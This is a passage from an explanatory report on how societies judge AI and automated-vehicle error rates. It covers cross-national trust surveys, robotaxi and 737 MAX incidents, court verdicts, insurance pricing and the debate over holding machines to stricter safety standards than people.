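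Experience with AI seems to matter more for individuals than for countries. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited about it, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little, though people who like AI may simply read more about it. Awareness of AI is much higher in richer countries, but people there are not more excited about it. Experience may also make people more critical, which would help explain why trust fell as use spread.

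*Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision making* (2024) studied 1,921 people in 20 countries and found that those who understood statistics better trusted algorithms less with important decisions, but more with minor ones when they knew the algorithm well. A country that taught its citizens more about AI could therefore come to demand more of it in medicine and less in shopping.

Trust in institutions is the best supported of these explanations. Gillespie and colleagues found that the best predictor of a person's trust in AI was whether they thought current laws were adequate and had confidence in the governments, companies and other organisations using it. Pew found that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks, and that Indians were much less concerned about AI than Americans or Greeks. High trust did not always go with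 low concern, however. In Indonesia, 74% of people trusted their government to regulate AI, but the share who were mainly concerned about AI was about the same as in the typical country.

This kind of trust may depend on which party is in power. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the country to regulate AI in 2025, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Those figures might reverse if control of the government changed hands, even if AI systems stayed the same.

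Trust in government is also hard to separate from the type of government. *WEIRD attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its regulation*, from the Washington think tank AEI, reports that a country's score on *The Economist*'s Democracy Index was the most reliable predictor of low trust in AI. Democratic countries also tend to be richer, and their citizens may feel freer to criticise the authorities in a survey.

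Media coverage could matter too, but these surveys did not measure it. Pew asked how much people had heard or read about AI, not whether the news was good or bad. A proper test would compare coverage of the same kind of failure in several countries and track people's opinions before and after.

### When nobody knows the error rate

Most surveys of trust leave people to guess how often AI fails, and their guesses may differ between countries. Suppose Indians and Germans would both accept errors in 5% of cases. If Indians assume that AI is wrong 3% of the time and Germans assume 20%, a survey will find much more trust in India, even though both groups tolerate the same error rate. This problem is realistic, since respondents to the German survey by Rebitschek and colleagues expected algorithms to be wrong in 20–30% of cases.

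People may also dislike not knowing an AI's error rate, whether or not they worry that it is high. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described a similar preference in 1961. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, even though they have no reason to think the second urn contains fewer red ones. Uncertainty avoidance should matter more when the error rate is unknown than when it is stated, because Hofstede used the term for discomfort with ambiguity, which he distinguished from reluctance to take risks.

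None of the cross-country studies described here tested whether countries differ in how people react to missing evidence, separately from the error rate they accept. Liu and colleagues always stated the risk, while the large surveys never did. A researcher could tell some people in each country that a program misses 5% of cancers, others that it misses between 1% and 9%, and others that nobody has measured its miss rate. If Japanese and British respondents gave similar answers to the first version but different answers to the last, the two countries would differ in their reaction to missing evidence and not in the error rate they accept.

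In a country where people dislike unknown error rates, they might accept a new machine once an independent body had tested it, even if the test confirmed that it makes mistakes. Where people object to the error rate itself, the machine would have to make fewer errors.

### Problems with comparing countries

The two large surveys had very different results for India. In Gillespie and colleagues' online survey, 92% of Indian respondents used AI at least every few months. Pew interviewed Indians face to face a few months later, and only 46% had heard or read even a little about AI. The main reason for the difference is probably who took part, since 87% of the Indians in the online sample had a university degree.

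Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that their samples in emerging economies were better educated than the general population, but the gap with advanced economies remained after they adjusted for age and education. This makes the gap more credible among internet users. The survey didn't include people without internet access, so it cannot show what they think.

People in different countries also use answer scales differently. Some tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes, while others avoid strong answers. In Pew's survey, 61% of South Koreans and 55% of Japanese people chose "equally concerned and excited", compared with 34% of Israelis. South Koreans may truly have mixed feelings, or they may be more inclined to pick the middle option, which would make them look less concerned than they are.

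Translation creates a similar problem. Gillespie and colleagues had professionals translate their questions and different translators put them back into English, while Karpus and colleagues checked key parts of their Japanese instructions with Google Translate. Even a careful translation may not preserve how strong an answer sounds. Liu and colleagues counted people who found a risk "easy to accept", and if that phrase sounded more demanding in Chinese than in Korean, Chinese respondents would appear less tolerant. The ratio between human and machine drivers is safer to compare across countries, because both groups of respondents within a country answered in the same language.

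Finally, a country is not a culture. Karpus and colleagues say that they use "culture" to mean country of residence, but readers can easily take their result as evidence about Japanese tradition. Differences within a country can be larger than those between countries. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited about AI, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and older. That 31-point gap is wider than the 20-point gap between the most and least excited countries in Pew's survey.

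### Whether public opinion predicts national rules

Countries where people worry more about AI do not always regulate it more strictly. Americans are among the most worried, with half mainly concerned about AI, but no federal standard sets a minimum level of driving skill for automated cars. People in China trust AI much more, yet their government approves automated cars model by model and limits them to particular roads.

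Britain fits the prediction better. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons felt nervous about products and services that use AI, compared with an average of 50% across 32 countries. British law also compares automated cars with careful drivers instead of average ones. But ministers proposed not to adopt an even higher standard, partly to avoid delaying the cars. Finland and Hungary follow the same EU vehicle rules, although Hungarians are more than twice as likely as Finns to trust AI.

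Attitudes have not reliably predicted where companies introduce the technology either. Karpus suggested in *Philosophy*, an announcement of the 2025 experiment from his university, LMU Munich, that driverless taxis might take off in Tokyo long before Berlin, London or New York because people in Japan treat robots with more respect. By then, Waymo was already carrying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, even though players in the United States had been more willing to exploit machines.

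Rules on AI may shape public opinion as much as they respond to it. When asked whether current laws and safeguards were enough to make AI safe, people in China gave an average of 5.2 out of 7, compared with 3.6 in Britain and 3.4 in the United States. Strict approval may be one reason people in China are willing to trust AI. If so, a government that relaxed its rules because the public seemed tolerant could lose the trust it was relying on.

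## How accidents and court cases change the threshold

A machine with a good average record can still lose permission to operate after one failure. Officials look at what went wrong, whether the company told them everything, and whether the failure could happen again, and they rarely recalculate an error rate.

### Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the earlier positions it needed to predict Herzberg's path. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to reduce false alarms. The safety driver was looking at a phone.

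Uber's cars had driven only about 3 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.03 deaths over that distance. One death in so few miles was weak evidence about Uber's long-run death rate, but the investigation revealed faults that could have killed other pedestrians. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, while other companies kept driving in the state.

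On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023).

In its order suspending Cruise's permit to carry the public, California's DMV gave as its two main reasons that the cars might be unable to respond safely after hitting a pedestrian and that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover at a meeting the day after the crash. The DMV also cited this omission in its order suspending Cruise's driverless testing permit. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the dragging aloud. A law firm that Cruise hired later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video but that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing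 all of it.

The omission mattered because the DMV relies on companies for most of its information. If a company leaves out the worst part of a crash, officials have less reason to believe its other reports, including those used to calculate its crash rate. In 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

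### Waymo's school buses and the child in Santa Monica

Waymo's school bus problem began with a software update in August 2025. Its cars stopped for school buses but sometimes drove on while children could still be crossing, because the software classified the cars as blocking the bus. NHTSA opened an inquiry that October. Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA reasoned that there had probably been other incidents besides the one it knew about.

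Waymo changed the software in November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, though none had hit anyone because of the fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and still decided on the recall.

Austin's school district counted 19 illegal school bus passings by Waymo vehicles and asked the company to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

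The incidents continued after the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, describes one from January. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally during the same stop. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix.

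On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports Waymo's claims that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

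Waymo's comparison is about how quickly a driver would have braked. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) raises the question of whether the car was cautious enough before it braked, given that it was near a school at drop-off time. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before the crash site, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Braking distance depends on the square of speed, so braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would stop one travelling at 15.9 mph (the square root of 17² − 6²). A car that had stayed at 15 mph might therefore have stopped in time, assuming it saw the child at the same point. Even if Waymo's car reacted better than a careful driver would have, it could still have been going too fast for the conditions.

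### The freeway ban

Waymo restricted its service most seriously after incidents that injured nobody. In April 2026 its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, and in May seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped using freeways, updated its software and began returning to them on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

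On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another closure near San Francisco. The next day one tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and a video of it spread widely. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company was still working on the freeway fix.

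| | Uber, 2018 | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo and school buses, 2025–26 | Waymo on freeways, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | One death | One serious injury | No collisions linked to the recalled fault | No injuries or collisions in the closed lanes |
| Disclosure | Police released video within days | Cruise did not mention the dragging | Bus cameras recorded incidents, and Waymo described the fault in a recall report | Waymo had reported earlier incidents to NHTSA |
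| Who acted | Arizona's governor | California DMV | NHTSA | California DMV |
| What stopped | Uber's testing | All Cruise's driverless driving | Nothing | Driverless freeway trips |
| Return | In Pittsburgh after nine months, with two employees in each car | Cruise never regained its California driverless permits | Not applicable | When Waymo proves it can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards |

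### Why the outcomes differed

The severity of harm alone does not explain these decisions. The freeway incidents led to a ban, but Waymo faced no restriction after the child's injury in Santa Monica. Recurrence explains more, since the DMV acted after Waymo's fix for construction zones had failed. But Waymo kept driving in Austin even though its fix for school buses also seems to have failed.

The responses differed partly because the authorities had different powers. California's DMV can suspend a permit immediately, while NHTSA usually investigates a defect first and Texas law barred Austin from regulating automated cars. California also adopted rules in April 2026 that let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or operation in bad weather, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*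 (2026). A regulator with this power can ban freeway driving without stopping trips on city streets. That response made sense for a fault confined to freeways. Cruise's fault could have recurred on any street, and the company's omission cast doubt on everything else it had reported.

Waymo's much longer safety record may also have helped it avoid a complete suspension, but there are too few cases to separate the effect of its record from that of its disclosures and the milder harm.

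### Data against single incidents

State highway safety officials think individual incidents receive too much weight. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reported in July 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than people, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complained about "overreactions caused by a single viral video". In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), he said people expected automated cars to be flawless while quietly accepting more than 36,000 road deaths a year. He wanted regulators to judge the cars by data from millions of miles.

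This is a good argument against banning a fleet because one car hit someone. It is weaker against the freeway restriction, because an average can hide a serious danger in a small part of a fleet's driving. Suppose Waymo's cars had their reported rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles on 98% of their miles and ten times that rate on the other 2%. The overall rate would be 0.79, which is 79% below the human rate of 3.77. On the 2%, though, the rate would be 6.7, which is 78% above the human rate.

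The data Adkins wants can also arrive too late. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo decided to recall 3,791 vehicles four days after one empty car drove into a flooded road. If Waymo had waited for enough similar events to measure a rate, it would have exposed passengers to a fault that engineers already understood.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators already had a numerical threshold for the 737 MAX, but Boeing put a dangerous failure in the wrong category. The airliner's large engines changed how it handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the oncoming air.

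Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" instead of catastrophic, so the allowed rate was about one per 100,000 flight hours instead of one per billion. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe also did not apply, so relying on one sensor seemed acceptable.

The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about three seconds, then switch off the motor that moved the tail if necessary. Boeing's simulator tests moved the tail but left out the other alarms a broken sensor would set off. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic, according to a later congressional investigation. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and it left the system out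 of the pilots' manual.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew realize they should switch off the motor, and they landed safely. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft, met the same fault and crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another sensor failed, killing 157. That crew did switch off the motor, but they could not move the tail by hand at high speed and turned the motor back on.

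By then the MAX had made roughly half a million flights. If those flights averaged two hours, there were three unintended activations in about a million hours, well within the limit of about ten for a major condition. But two of the three crews could not do what the calculation assumed, and both flights crashed. Two crashes in a million hours is about 2,000 times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

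After the first crash, the FAA told airlines to remind pilots of the procedure. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix, but the FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash. The United States grounded it two days after China did and kept it grounded for 20 months.

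The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once each time the nose gets too high, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator. A US law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and the FAA to review its assumptions about how pilots respond. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The limit of one in a billion did not change, because the classification and the assumptions behind it were wrong, not the limit.

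### How courts judge a failure

Courts decide whether someone should pay for a particular injury, so they set a standard only after the failure. In a negligence case, the court compares what a person or company did with what a reasonable one would have done. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this in 1947 as a comparison between the cost of a precaution, *B*, and the expected harm it would prevent. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

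*B* < *P* × *L*

where *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is its size. Suppose a $200 camera would prevent an accident costing $10 million. If the chance of that accident is one in 100,000 per car, the expected harm is $100 and leaving out the camera is reasonable. At one in 20,000, the expected harm is $500 and leaving it out is negligent.

Under product liability law, a product can be defective because of a manufacturing mistake, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. In many American states, someone who claims that a design was unsafe must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. Courts then compare the machine with a better machine, not with a human. A car that crashes 80% less often than people could still be defective if a cheap change would have prevented the crash in question. As engineers find better designs, this standard can become stricter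 even if human driving stays the same.

Victims often struggle to prove a defect in software they cannot inspect. An EU directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. Under British law, the insurer must compensate people hurt by a car that was driving itself, so they do not have to prove a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

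### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to find a dropped phone, and the car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and should have monitored their attention better. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla had to pay about $43 million of the roughly $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

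The jury held Tesla partly responsible for the crash even though a human had made an obvious mistake. Its verdict concerned whether a safer design or better warnings could have prevented this crash, so it did not need to decide whether drivers crash less often with Autopilot than without it.

Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. They argued that excessive damages discourage useful innovation. If the court based the limit on Tesla's own share of the compensation, the total would fall from $243 million to about $172 million, but the finding that Tesla was partly at fault would stand.

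### Jurors and doctors who ignore AI

When doctors use AI, a record of its advice may also make their own mistakes look worse. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The mistake was the same in each version, but the AI's result varied.

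| Share who sided with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI raised the radiologist's risk of losing the lawsuit by 13 to 17 percentage points compared with using no AI. The radiologist got little protection when the AI made the same mistake. A radiologist worried about lawsuits might therefore follow the AI's alarms even when they look false, sending more healthy patients for tests. Telling participants how often the AI's alarms were wrong tended to reduce support for the patient, so publishing error rates could make it safer for doctors to use their own judgement.

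In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 people to judge doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. When the AI recommended standard care, people judged doctors more favourably for accepting the advice. When it recommended unusual care, doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting it. Participants in both experiments read short descriptions and answered alone, while real jurors hear experts and argue with each other. The results are therefore better evidence of how an AI's advice changes people's initial judgement of a doctor than of how often patients would win in court.

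### What insurers charge for errors

Insurers turn an error rate into a price by multiplying the expected number of claims by their average cost, then adding expenses and a margin for uncertainty. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims from 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. Human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance. If property claims cost $6,000 each and injury claims $30,000, expected claims would cost about 4.9 cents a mile for human drivers and 0.45 cents for Waymo.

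Rare, very large claims can outweigh this saving. If an insurer expected one verdict the size of the one in Benavides every ten billion miles, it would have to add 2.4 cents a mile to the premium, more than five times the cost of Waymo's ordinary claims. No robotaxi company has driven far enough to show how often such verdicts will occur, so the insurer has to guess and charge for the uncertainty.

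A faulty update to shared software could also lead to hundreds of similar claims in a week. An insurer can respond by limiting the total it will pay, buying reinsurance or refusing certain risks.

Insurers have responded to AI both by lowering prices and by trying to exclude it from cover. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade began offering Tesla owners about half off its per-mile price when the car's driver-assistance software was in use. A few months earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported that several large insurers were asking American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A company without cover would have to pay for its system's errors itself, which could keep a small developer off the market even if a regulator considered its error rate acceptable.

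## Whether machines should be held to a stricter standard

California barred Waymo's cars from freeways even though they crash far less often than human drivers overall. A decision like this can lead to more deaths if passengers then make the same trips with human drivers. This is the main argument for holding machines and people to the same standard. A death matters as much whether a person or a computer was driving, so if the machine causes fewer deaths, every month of delay allows some deaths that it would have prevented.

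In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Slotkin (2026) notes that Waymo's cars made the news when they stalled in a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, although nobody was hurt. About 115 Americans die in crashes on an average day, mostly without national attention. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues that policymakers should compare AI in general with how people really behave, not with an ideal world.

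### What waiting would cost

Taken literally, equal treatment means releasing a car as soon as it is slightly safer than a human driver. Kalra and Groves, two researchers at the American research institute RAND, compared that policy with waiting for a nearly perfect car. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) describes the model they used. The user supplies assumptions about how fast traffic grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, how quickly automated cars spread and improve, and whether older ones can be upgraded. The model uses these to calculate yearly deaths with and without automated cars.

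RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two examples.

| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer than people | By 2035 | At release |
| Cars do 80% of all driving | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. Early release saved more lives in the long term under all 500 sets of assumptions the researchers tried.

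Releasing imperfect automated cars early can save lives mainly by putting more of them on the road before better software arrives. Suppose human drivers would kill 36,000 people a year, and automated cars take over another 2% of all driving each year after release. The cars are 10% safer than people for the next five years and 90% safer after that, and older cars receive the better software. Over 20 years, releasing them now saves about 127,000 lives, while releasing them in five years saves about 78,000. Waiting therefore results in about 50,000 more deaths, only about 1,100 of them in the first five years.

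The result depends heavily on how fast people adopt the cars. If the nearly perfect cars took over 3.3% of driving each year instead of 2%, waiting would save just as many lives over the 20 years.

The right standard also depends on how cars improve. Kalra and Groves thought large safety gains "may be difficult prior to deployment" (quoted in Canadian Underwriter, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, 2017). Waymo has since reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 271 million driverless miles, less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. It needed public roads to achieve this, but not mass sales. This weakens the case for selling cars that are barely better than human drivers, but not the case for expanding a fleet that is already much safer.

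Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative", according to Medical Xpress (2017), partly because nobody agreed on how to compare the cars with human drivers. This is a serious problem for a threshold of 10%, because Kalra's earlier work with Paddock found that it would take 11 billion miles of driving to show that a car was even 20% less deadly than people. RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a self-driving company, and said this had not influenced the research.

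### A margin for uncertainty

A machine that looks slightly safer than people may be more dangerous. In the IIHS study, human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. If a new fleet had 16 crashes in 5 million miles, compared with about 20 for people over the same distance, it would look 21% safer. But the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10 to 26 crashes, so the fleet could be anywhere from 52% safer to 29% more dangerous.

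A cautious regulator could require the whole interval to be below the human rate.

| Miles driven | Crashes expected from people | Most crashes the fleet could have | Apparent improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 20 | 11 | 46% |
| 50 million | 203 | 175 | 14% |
| 500 million | 2,030 | 1,941 | 4% |

The regulator applies a parity standard throughout, but a machine with little evidence behind it has to look much better than people to pass. The extra margin is a reason to be strict with new machines, and it nearly disappears as evidence accumulates.

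The margin also keeps out some machines that are safer than people. A fleet that was truly 30% safer would fail the test at 5 million miles about three times out of four. Limiting the size of the fleet may be better than delaying it. Even if the fleet were 29% more dangerous than people, it would cause only about six more crashes than human drivers over those 5 million miles, and the results would help the regulator decide whether to let it grow.

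People disagree most about how much evidence on deaths to require. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, the engineer Koopman dismissed Waymo's claims to be saving lives as "hype" when the company was giving 50,000 rides a week. Koopman calculated that, at that pace, Waymo would have needed about 20 years without a death to show that it was as safe as human drivers. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* accepts that deaths are too rare to settle the matter, but points to ample data on injuries and airbag deployments. If each death is divided equally among the vehicles involved, as Koopman prefers, Waymo had about 0.47 deaths in its first 127 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 1.6.

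Using injuries to predict deaths is reasonable if similar mistakes cause both. The prediction could fail if self-driving cars share a rare fault that kills many people at once.

### One fault in every car

Two hypothetical fleets each have 10,000 cars and average one serious crash a day. In the first, cars crash independently. In the second, a shared fault has a one-in-10,000 chance each day of making every car crash. The second fleet has a 96% chance of completing its first year without a crash. Its millions of miles would be very misleading evidence of safety, because all the cars driving on a given day amount to a single test of the shared fault.

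In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) warn that a bad software update, an overloaded phone network or a power cut could affect hundreds of cars at once. The San Francisco power cut was a mild example. Waymo's cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes sent remote staff requests for confirmation. Slotkin reports that these requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Several cars stopped at the same junctions. Waymo reported that its fleet got through more than 7,000 dark junctions, and no cars crashed.

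A company with 10,000 self-driving cars can limit the harm from a faulty update by sending it to 100 of them first. Aviation regulators require the most harmful failures to be the rarest, and road regulators could apply the same rule to faults that can affect a whole fleet. But the risk of such faults is not a reason to require machines to have fewer ordinary crashes than people.

### Moving harm to other people

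*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that a fall in total deaths might still be unacceptable if more cyclists died. Koopman and Widen quote a case from Goodall in which a car kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Banning the car would result in 900 more deaths overall, but allowing it would kill 100 more people who never chose to ride in it.

A self-driving car that saves some people but endangers others is acceptable only if the benefit to the first group can justify the risk to the second. A regulator may be able to avoid this choice by requiring the car to drive more slowly near pedestrians. Koopman and Widen want no added risk for vulnerable groups, but concede that this requirement could reduce the total benefit.

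So far, Waymo's cars do not seem to pose this dilemma. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. A tall, heavy car with a human driver can also protect its occupants at the expense of pedestrians, so the objection isn't specific to machines.

### Expecting machines to improve

Engineers can correct a mistake in every car within days or weeks, while retraining millions of drivers would take years. It therefore seems reasonable to expect more of machines over time. Koopman and Widen predict that people will object to a pattern of crashes that a manufacturer could prevent at reasonable cost, even if total harm has fallen.

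A known fault is a good reason to make a company fix its cars, but often a poor reason to ban them in the meantime. Suppose a fleet has 20 injury crashes a month where human drivers would have 100, and two of the 20 come from a fault that will take three months to fix. Over those three months, the fleet would have 60 crashes, six of them from the fault. If it were grounded, people making the same trips would have 300. If the fault occurs only in certain places, a narrower restriction like California's freeway ban can lead to fewer crashes than either option.

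### Early failures and public trust

Early crashes could also turn people against a technology that would later save many lives. Kalra told RAND that a major backlash "could grind the industry to a halt", and thought the best time to release the cars was probably when they were somewhere between slightly safer than the average driver and nearly perfect. In the 20-year example, early release would lose its advantage if a bad start slowed the yearly growth in automated driving's share of all driving from 2 percentage points to about 1.2.

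Evidence of such a backlash is limited so far. Uber's fatal crash in 2018 and Cruise's crash in 2023 led to suspensions for those companies, but competitors kept driving and Waymo later expanded. But experiments show that one algorithm's failure can lower people's confidence in others, so a worse crash could have wider effects.

There is also a moral objection to setting a stricter threshold for this reason. If the public is wrong to judge machines more harshly, some people will die because of that mistake while a safer car waits for approval. A regulator could instead publish crash data and explain its decisions, and delay release only if there were good evidence that an early launch would slow adoption.

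### Who answers for a mistake

Unlike a human driver, a computer that kills someone cannot be sent to prison. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) concludes that responsibility must remain with the people and organisations that develop and use the machine. Koopman and Widen want the law to hold a manufacturer responsible when its software drives negligently. They argue that a good average safety record is no defence, just as saving 1,000 lives does not entitle a person to commit a homicide.

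Uber's crash in Tempe shows how responsibility can fall on the person closest to the accident. Federal investigators found serious failings in Uber's safety culture as well as inattention by the safety driver. The driver received supervised probation after a plea deal, while prosecutors did not charge the company.

This is an argument for clear liability and compensation, not for a lower error rate. Halving the number of crashes would not help the remaining victims if they had nobody to sue. Making the manufacturer pay them and answer in court would meet the objection even if the crash rate stayed the same. Liability may still reduce crashes by making them more expensive for the manufacturer.

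A duty to report is also separate from the error rate. IIHS president David Harkey said that current data collection was not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion continuously. Ordinary drivers don't have to report their mileage to a federal regulator, but it is reasonable to ask more of a company whose software may control thousands of cars.

### The same expectations for radiologists and AI

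Mazurowski (2021), in *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?*, argues that AI and radiologists should meet the same expectations because the aim is the most accurate reading of a scan. Hospitals usually want AI to match the average radiologist, a standard that about half of radiologists would fail. Mazurowski still wants rigorous assessment of AI, but thinks radiologists should face it too. Equal treatment could therefore mean raising the standard for people rather than lowering it for machines.

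Suppose five radiologists read the same number of scans and miss 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 14% of cancers. Software that misses 10% would match their average. If it took over the two weakest readers' scans, the average miss rate would fall from 10% to 8.8%. Mazurowski raises this possibility, but a hospital would struggle to identify the weakest readers. A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year might see only about 30 cancers, so missing 14% rather than 10% would mean missing about one more cancer a year. Reliable comparisons would need large test sets with known answers.

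Mazurowski also questions whether AI should have to explain its decisions when people explain theirs so poorly. In one experiment, researchers asked some people whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller than 150 metres and others whether it was taller than 25 metres, then asked both groups to estimate its height. The first group's estimates were almost three times as high. People can be influenced like this without noticing, so a radiologist's account of a decision may leave out what caused it.

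Others think explanation matters for its own sake or because it helps doctors catch mistakes. The review *Beyond the algorithm* cites concerns that doctors cannot judge the reliability of an opaque program, especially where second opinions are scarce. *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* reports that some participants in German focus groups would accept an unexplained diagnosis if the AI had proved more accurate, while about as many were not persuaded by this.

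Requiring AI to explain its decisions can lead to more errors. If an opaque program missed 8% of cancers and an explainable one missed 12%, requiring explanations would mean missing four more cancers in every 100. The requirement might still be worthwhile if the explanations helped doctors find at least four of the 12 cancers the explainable program missed, which a trial could test.

### Several tests instead of one

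Koopman and Widen propose replacing the single comparison with human drivers with six criteria:

1. a positive risk balance against people driving comparable cars in comparable conditions
2. as little transfer of risk as possible, and none to vulnerable groups
3. almost no negligent driving, and good defensive driving
4. compliance with the industry's safety standards
5. no unreasonable risk from any particular behaviour
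6. attention to ethics and fairness, including openness and accountability.

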